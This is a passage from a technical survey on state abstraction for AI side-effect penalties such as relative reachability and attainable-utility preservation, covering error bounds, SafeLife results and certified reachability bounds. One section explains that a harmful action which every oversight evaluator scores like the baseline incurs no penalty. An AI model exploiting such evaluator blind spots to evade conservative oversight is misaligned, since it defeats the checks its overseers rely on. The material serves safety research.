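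expected loss from restricting the actions + 2E[ν]/(1 − γ)

The paper in turn bounds E[ν] by the distance between the features of state-action pairs in the same block. Its experiments test the choice of actions, not this bound on merging.

The bound is too loose for the attainable-utility penalty, because ν also compares different actions in the same state. Each term of the penalty is a difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state, so it is at most ν for that reward, while the error bound is at least ν. In the vase world with nothing merged and γ = 0.9, the Q-values at A for the vase reward are 1 for "through" and 10 for the no-op, so ν is 9. The bound then allows an error of 90 in each Q-value, although the actual error is 0.

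### A condition that ignores rewards

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, give a condition that depends only on transitions, so an abstraction that meets it works for every reward. An abstract state u in their framework is a probability distribution ν(s|u) over ground states. The condition is that some combination of these distributions gives every ground transition:

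p(s'|s,a) = Σ_u c(u|s,a) ν(s'|u)

Optimal policies in the abstract model then correspond to optimal policies in the ground MDP, and the abstract optimal values are averages:

V(u) = Σ_s ν(s|u) V\*(s)

These averages can't be used directly as a table for the penalty. A value of 5 could come from two states worth 5 each, or from an intact vase worth 10 and a broken one worth 0. But a monitor that knows the ground state can again calculate the last step itself. Substituting the condition into the ground equation for Q\* gives

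Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_u c(u|s,a) V(u)

The penalty is therefore exact after all, provided that the monitor also has the ground rewards and the coefficients c.

This works for the doorbell that rings one step in ten, because the bell is ringing or silent in each next state with fixed probabilities. Two states that differ only in the bell can share an abstract state, with weight 1/10 on the ringing state and 9/10 on the silent one, even if the auxiliary rewards are random and the two states have different values.

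In a deterministic world where the no-op leaves the state unchanged, such as the vase world, the condition allows no reduction. Doing nothing in s leads to s with certainty, so some combination of the abstract distributions must put all its probability on s. This holds for every ground state, so the abstraction needs at least |S| distributions.

Zhao and colleagues' condition is in general neither weaker nor stronger than the one for MDP homomorphisms, which include bisimulations, although they describe it as strictly weaker. In their example, every transition is a mixture of two distributions, so two abstract states are enough, while a homomorphism may need at least three. But if the agent can stand still in the wide hallway described earlier, a bisimulation merges the cells in each row, while their condition merges nothing.

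### Rewards defined on a learned code

The constructions so far start from rewards and derive blocks from them. In large environments, it is easier to start with a learned representation and define the auxiliary rewards on it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did this in SafeLife, a set of game environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the environments, said that relative reachability and attainable-utility preservation needed further research before they could be applied to large, changing state spaces.

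SafeLife has billions of states, and the agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells. In three of the four tasks, it earns reward for maintaining grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth it earns reward for removing red cells. The reward ignores green cells, which the agent can easily disturb. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from the one that would have developed without the agent.

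Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward and trained the agent in three stages:

1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder learned to compress what it saw into a single number and reconstruct it. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. A network learned the Q-values of this reward for one million steps.
3. The agent trained on the task reward minus the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

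The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Build, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build, with cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

An agent with a simpler penalty on any change from the initial state caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks, but usually earned no reward in the last one. Replacing the autoencoder with a random projection of the image worked well only in the last task, where it removed 48% of the side effects. The learned code therefore helped in some tasks, although the agents were tested in the same environments where they had trained.

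An auxiliary reward of this kind is the same for any two states with the same code. This also holds for the versions with longer codes, where each auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the code's entries. Two states with the same code can still have different Q-values, because they may lead to different codes later. A penalty can therefore reflect damage that doesn't immediately show in the code, but not a change that leaves the code the same after every possible sequence of later actions. If the Q-function takes only the code as input, any two states with the same code get the same penalty.

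Training an encoder on a single task's reward favors discarding green cells because they earn nothing. This autoencoder was trained to reconstruct images, so its objective didn't favor discarding them for that reason. But it wasn't trained to retain what people value, and one number can't describe 625 cells. The side-effect score covers only green cells, so the experiment doesn't show what else the code may have lost.

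A longer code should lose less information, but most tests with longer codes had more side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest that the Q-values of the resulting rewards were harder to learn. The results with four or eight auxiliary rewards were also surprising, because more rewards had reduced side effects in their earlier gridworlds. They suspect that one reward is often enough because destroying patterns lowers the optimal value of many rewards at once. If so, the penalty may protect a correct reward that the code doesn't represent exactly, but this depends on the environment, and the abstraction doesn't guarantee it.

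### Scores that aren't values

The scores q_i(s,a) that take the place of Q-values in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* may come from a smaller language model, a hand-written safety check or any other evaluator. For a baseline action a_0 in each state, the penalty is

Δ(s,a) = Σ_i |q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a_0)|

Merging states is exact for lookup if they have the same baseline action and each evaluator's action scores differ between them only by a constant, which cancels when the baseline action's score is subtracted. Grouping states by these differences takes a single pass, without repeated splitting. But the scores need not satisfy a Bellman equation, so the results about planning no longer apply. Someone also has to evaluate one member of each block and know that the other members would get the same result.

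The agent maximises U(s,a) − λΔ(s,a), where U is its own score for the action, and the method adjusts λ after each step according to whether the chosen action caused a loss. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target. But if every evaluator scores a harmful action the same as the baseline, Δ is 0, and the agent prefers the harmful action at every λ as long as its U is higher than the baseline's. Each loss raises λ, but this restricts only the actions that the evaluators can distinguish from the baseline.

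## How far off are the scores when merged states are only similar?

Exact merges are rare, since discounted relative reachability allows none and random auxiliary rewards almost always rule them out. A designer may therefore want to merge states whose values are close, which is acceptable if the error in the score has a known bound. Discounting makes such bounds easy to prove. Without discounting, two states can behave almost identically at every step and still differ completely in what the agent eventually reaches from them.

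### From stored values to scores

Suppose every reachability in a table is within ε of its true value. Relative reachability subtracts one entry from another for each target, so each difference is off by at most 2ε. Replacing negative differences with 0 doesn't increase the error, and neither does averaging over targets. The score is therefore off by at most 2ε, however many states there are.

The attainable-utility penalty also subtracts pairs of values, but it sums the results over n rewards, so its error can reach 2nε. If the Q-values are within 0.1 of the truth, the penalty could be off by 6 with Turner and colleagues' default of 30 rewards.

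The size of ε depends on which value the table stores for each block. If the true values in a block lie within δ of one another, storing their midpoint gives ε = δ/2, while storing the value of an arbitrary member can give ε = δ.

In the vase world, "through" has an undiscounted score of 0.5 and both steps of the detour score 0. With ε = 0.05, the stored score could be as low as 0.4 for "through" and as high as 0.1 for each step of the detour. The detour is then guaranteed to beat "through" only if β · (0.4 − 0.1 − 0.9 · 0.1) exceeds 0.9, so β must be above about 4.3 instead of 1.8. Once ε exceeds about 0.086, no β guarantees that the vase is saved.

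### Dividing by SCALE

Let P be the true penalty, S the true SCALE, and P' and S' the values computed from the table. The error in the scaled penalty has two parts:

P'/S' − P/S = (P' − P)/S' + (P/S) · (S − S')/S'

P' is within 2nε of P, and S' is within nε of S. If q = S/n is the average value of the no-op and ε is below q, the error is at most

ε(2 + P/S)/(q − ε)

The number of rewards cancels out of the limit, but the limit grows rapidly as q approaches ε. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, under which the no-op is worth 0.6 and an action is worth 0.1. The scaled penalty is 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. If the table swaps these two values, each is off by 0.5. The unscaled penalty is still 0.5, but the scaled penalty rises to 0.5/0.1 = 5.

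This can happen when doing nothing leads to shutdown, because the no-op then has a low value for every auxiliary reward. When the no-op has a high value, the error in the scaled penalty is small. If q is 125, half the maximum at γ = 0.996 for rewards between 0 and 1, and P is no larger than S, then even ε = 1 changes the scaled penalty by at most 3/124 ≈ 0.024.

### Approximate versions of the classes

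Abel and colleagues define four classes in which merged states have to agree only up to ε.

| Class | What may differ by at most ε between merged states |
|---|---|
| Approximate Q\* | Q\*(s,a) for each action |
| Approximate model | The reward of each action, and its probability of leading into each block |
| Multinomial | Q\*(s,a) divided by the sum of Q\* over all actions |
| Boltzmann | e^Q\*(s,a) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions |

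The last two classes also limit how much the sums can differ. Without that limit, the multinomial class would suit the scaled penalty for a single auxiliary reward, |Q\*(s,a)/Q\*(s,no-op) − 1|, which depends only on the ratio of the two Q-values. If the no-op and an action have Q-values of 10 and 1 in one state and 1 and 0.1 in another, the penalties are 9 and 0.9, but the scaled penalty is 0.9 in both. With several rewards, this works only if all their Q-values differ between the two states by the same factor.

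For the approximate Q\* class, Abel and colleagues prove that planning in the averaged model gives Q-values within ε/(1 − γ) of the ground ones. A short proof starts from the weighted average of Q\* over each block, which is within ε of every member's value. Updating these averages once in the averaged model changes them by at most γε, because the update differs from the ground equation only in using block averages for the values of the next states. Further updates change them by at most γ²ε, γ³ε and so on, so the total change is at most γε/(1 − γ). Adding the initial ε gives ε/(1 − γ).

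If the condition holds for all n auxiliary rewards, planning therefore gives a penalty within 2nε/(1 − γ) of its true value. At γ = 0.996, merging Q-values that differ by 0.004 can cause an error of 2 for each reward.

The main theorem of the same paper bounds a different quantity, the return the agent loses on its task by following the abstract policy. For the approximate Q\* class, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². This bound does not cover side effects. The three position blocks of the vase world satisfy the condition for the task with ε = 0, but the penalty for breaking the vase is off by 9.

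The bound on task loss is also very loose. At γ = 0.95, the value used in the paper's experiments, the bound is 800ε, while no return can exceed 20, so it is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. In the experiments, the actual loss depended heavily on the environment. In a random MDP with 100 states, exact Q\*-irrelevance merged nothing, and raising ε gradually reduced both the number of blocks and the return. In a taxi problem, both stayed roughly constant up to ε of about 0.02 and then fell sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the single goal, since an agent that lacks the information to reach it earns no reward. Auxiliary rewards for reaching a single state could produce the same sharp drop in return.

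### Similar transitions

The approximate model class can be checked without knowing the optimal values. To bound the values, suppose that, for each action, the rewards of merged states differ by at most ε_r and their probabilities of moving into any set of blocks differ by at most ε_p. Let B be the largest difference in Q\* between merged states, and W the difference between the highest and lowest V\* in the MDP.

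Within a block, V\* also varies by at most B. If low(b) is the lowest V\* in block b, then for merged states s1 and s2

Q\*(s1,a) − Q\*(s2,a) ≤ ε_r + γ[B + Σ_b (P(s1,a,b) − P(s2,a,b)) low(b)]

The sum is at most ε_p W, because at most ε_p of the probability moves from low-valued blocks to high-valued ones. So B ≤ ε_r + γ(B + ε_p W), and solving for B gives

B ≤ (ε_r + γ ε_p W)/(1 − γ)

Abel and colleagues derive a different limit, ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ), but their proof treats states in the same block as equally valuable, and the limit can be too small. Suppose γ = 0.9, one state never changes, and another has a probability of 0.001 per step of moving to a third state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. There are no other rewards. The first two states then have values of 0 and about 0.089. If they are merged, the limit from Abel and colleagues allows a difference of only 0.028,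 while the formula above allows 0.09.

### Discounted reachability

The inequality R(s1;x) ≥ R(s1;s2) · R(s2;x) also holds with discounting. If the agent can get from s1 to s2 within k steps in a deterministic world, then R(s1;s2) is at least γ_r^k, so

R(s2;x) − R(s1;x) ≤ (1 − γ_r^k) · R(s2;x) ≤ 1 − γ_r^k

If the agent can also get back within k steps, the values of the two states differ by at most 1 − γ_r^k for every target. For γ_r = 0.99 and k = 3, this is about 0.03. This bound cannot be tightened, because the difference is exactly 1 − γ_r^k when the target x is s2 and the shortest path to it takes k steps. A table indexed by pairs of blocks merges targets as well as starting states, so the values that share an entry can differ by up to 1 − γ_r^(2k), or about 0.06 in this example.

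The rule that discounted relative reachability allows no exact merge can therefore cost very little. In the vase world, the agent can get between any two positions in at most two steps without changing the vase's condition. With γ_r = 0.99, a two-block table that records only this condition and stores midpoints gives these scores:

| At A with the vase intact | Six ground states | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|
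| "Through" | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| "Around" | 0.013 | 0 |

The only visible error removes the small penalty for standing at D, which a designer probably didn't want. But at the same γ_r, the limit rises with the distance between states, from 0.18 at 20 steps apart to 0.63 at 100 steps.

### A loop that leaks

Without discounting, a small difference in transition probabilities can produce a large difference in reachability. Suppose a machine runs in one of two loops, and the agent cannot influence it. In the sound loop, it runs forever. In the leaking loop, it falls into a trap with probability 0.0001 at each step. The loops behave almost identically at each step, but the probability of ever reaching the trap is 0 from the sound loop and 1 from the leaking loop. It is 1 from the leaking loop because the chance of surviving N steps, 0.9999^N, tends to 0 as N grows.

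With discounting, the reachability of the trap from the leaking loop solves R = γ_r(0.0001 + 0.9999 R).

| γ_r | Reachability of the trap, leaking loop | Sound loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The limit on B applies to discounted reachability, with no rewards before arrival and W = 1. If the transitions of merged states differ by at most ε_p, their discounted reachability of any union of blocks differs by at most γ_r ε_p/(1 − γ_r). At γ_r = 0.99 this limit is 0.0099, close to the actual gap.

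Discounting does this by giving little weight to anything that takes thousands of steps. With γ_r = 0.99, merging the two loops barely changes the score, but a leak that is certain to end in the trap also barely changes it. The attainable-utility penalty always uses discounted values, so it has the same protection and the same drawback. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step outside the trap and γ = 0.996, the sound loop has value 250 and the leaking one about 244.

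### Limits for undiscounted reachability

Spork and colleagues collect and extend the known limits for Markov chains. Two states are ε-bisimilar if they have the same label and their next steps can be paired so that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the paired successors are again ε-bisimilar.

This kind of similarity doesn't by itself divide the states into blocks. In one example, each state in a row is 1/n-bisimilar to the next, but the first never moves to a certain labelled state and the last always does. Repeatedly merging similar neighbours would put the first and last states in one block. Requiring the relation to be a partition avoids this, but there may be no unique coarsest partition. Deciding whether such a partition relates two given chains is NP-complete, although checking a proposed partition takes polynomial time.

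How much the reachability of a goal can differ between ε-bisimilar states depends on the time allowed:

| Event | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal within k steps | 1 − (1 − ε)^k |
| Ever reaching it, with no further condition | 1 |
| Ever reaching it, with a separate label for states that cannot | ε × expected number of steps to the goal or such a state |

For the second row, Spork and colleagues give three states that are ε-bisimilar for every positive ε but reach the goal with probabilities 1/2, 0 and 1. They credit the result in the third row to Haesaert and colleagues and prove that it cannot be improved in general. In a chain that ends with probability 0.01 at each step, a difference of 0.001 in the transitions can change the probability of reaching the goal from 0.5 to 0.4. The expected number of steps is 100, so the limit is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, which equals the change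 in this example.

If the trap is the goal, the separate label rules out merging the two loops, because the sound loop cannot reach the trap. Suppose instead that a second loop leaks with probability 0.0002. Both loops then reach the trap with probability 1, so the true difference is 0, but the limit is still 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.5. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) reports the same weakness in its general limits for reaching a goal before a deadline. These limits approach 1 as the deadline grows, while the true difference usually stays much smaller.

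Even exact bisimulation gives little protection if the transition probabilities are estimates. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies a distance between states that limits how much any reachability probability can differ. If the chain is run from both states at once, the distance is the smallest probability of their labels ever differing that can be achieved by coordinating the random steps. It is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar. In one example, an arbitrarily small change in the transitions raises the distance from 0.05 to 1.

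Fatmi and colleagues prove that the distance between bisimilar states stays small under every small change if and only if runs from the two states can be coordinated to meet in the same state with probability 1. Two corridors that lead to the same room pass this test. Two separate loops that runs never leave fail it, because the runs never meet and a tiny chance of leaving one loop would raise the distance to 1. They extend the test to states that are not bisimilar and give a polynomial-time algorithm, which they added to PRISM. They warn that merging bisimilar states may be dangerous when the probabilities are not known precisely.

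These results are for Markov chains. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, but the best policy for reaching a target may differ between merged states, so the limits don't apply directly to R(s;x).

### Certifying that a score stays below a limit

A verifier can do without a measure of similarity if it has limits on the reachabilities themselves. Let U(s;x) be a number known to be at least R(s;x), and L(s;x) a number known to be at most R(s;x). Then

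d_RR(s;s') ≤ (1/|S|) Σ_x max(U(s';x) − L(s;x), 0)

A certificate therefore needs an upper bound for the baseline state s' and a lower bound for the current state s. Upper bounds alone are not enough, because they don't rule out that the agent has lost access to every target except its current state. For the attainable-utility penalty, the verifier needs upper and lower bounds for both actions, since the penalty counts changes in either direction. Dividing by SCALE also requires a positive lower bound on SCALE.

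The simplest sound abstraction lets the agent choose its ground state whenever it enters a block. This can only help the agent, so the result is an upper bound on reachability. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, describe an earlier method that also gives only an upper bound on the greatest probability of reaching a target. Their own method gives both lower and upper bounds by turning the abstraction into a game. In each block, one player chooses the ground state and the other chooses an action available there. Chance then determines the next block.

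- If both players try to reach the target, the probability of success is an upper bound on R(s;T).
- If the first player tries to prevent it, the probability is a lower bound.

The true outcome lies between these two bounds because the first player could have chosen the real sequence of ground states. The target T has to be a block. In a small example, the greatest probability of reaching the target is 18/19 ≈ 0.947, and the game gives bounds of 0.889 and 1. If a single player made both choices, the lower bound would be 0.7.

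In the game, poor merges lead to wide bounds instead of wrong scores. In the earlier example where the agent can switch between s1 and s2, the averaged model gave a reachability of 1/2 for the goal, although the true value is 1. The first player in the game can always choose s2, from which no action leads directly to the goal, so the bounds are 0 and 1. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) has a similar case where a coarse abstraction gives bounds of 0.01 and 1 for the greatest probability, while a more precise one gives 0.01 for both. When the gap is wide, the verifier splits some blocks and tries again.

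The bounds can be tight in realistic models. Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested their method on Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device choose an unused network address. With 8 existing devices and 64 addresses, the abstraction reduced 838,905 states to 881. The probability of eventually choosing an unused address was 0.999987, with a lower bound of 0.999938 and an upper bound of 0.9999998.

de Alfaro and Roy (2006), in *Magnifying-Lens Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, also compute upper and lower bounds for each region of the state space, working through the regions one at a time. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds action labels to a game of this kind, so that it can also produce policies, and proves that the reachability bounds still hold.

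Relative reachability needs bounds for individual states, while the game gives them for blocks. Reaching a state requires reaching its block, so the upper bound for the block also holds for each member. The lower bound doesn't, unless the agent can get from every state in the block to every other with probability 1.

The two-block abstraction of the vase world meets this condition, but it still can't certify the detour. From the intact block, the upper bound on reaching the broken states is 1, because the first player can choose A. The lower bound is 0, because the first player can also choose D every time, and no action from D breaks the vase. "Around" leads from the intact block back to itself, so the formula uses an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 0 for the three broken states and gives a maximum score of 0.5, although the true score is 0. Giving A, D and B separate blocks while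 the vase is intact solves this. All states in a block then lead to the same blocks, so the first player's choices don't matter and the two bounds are equal.
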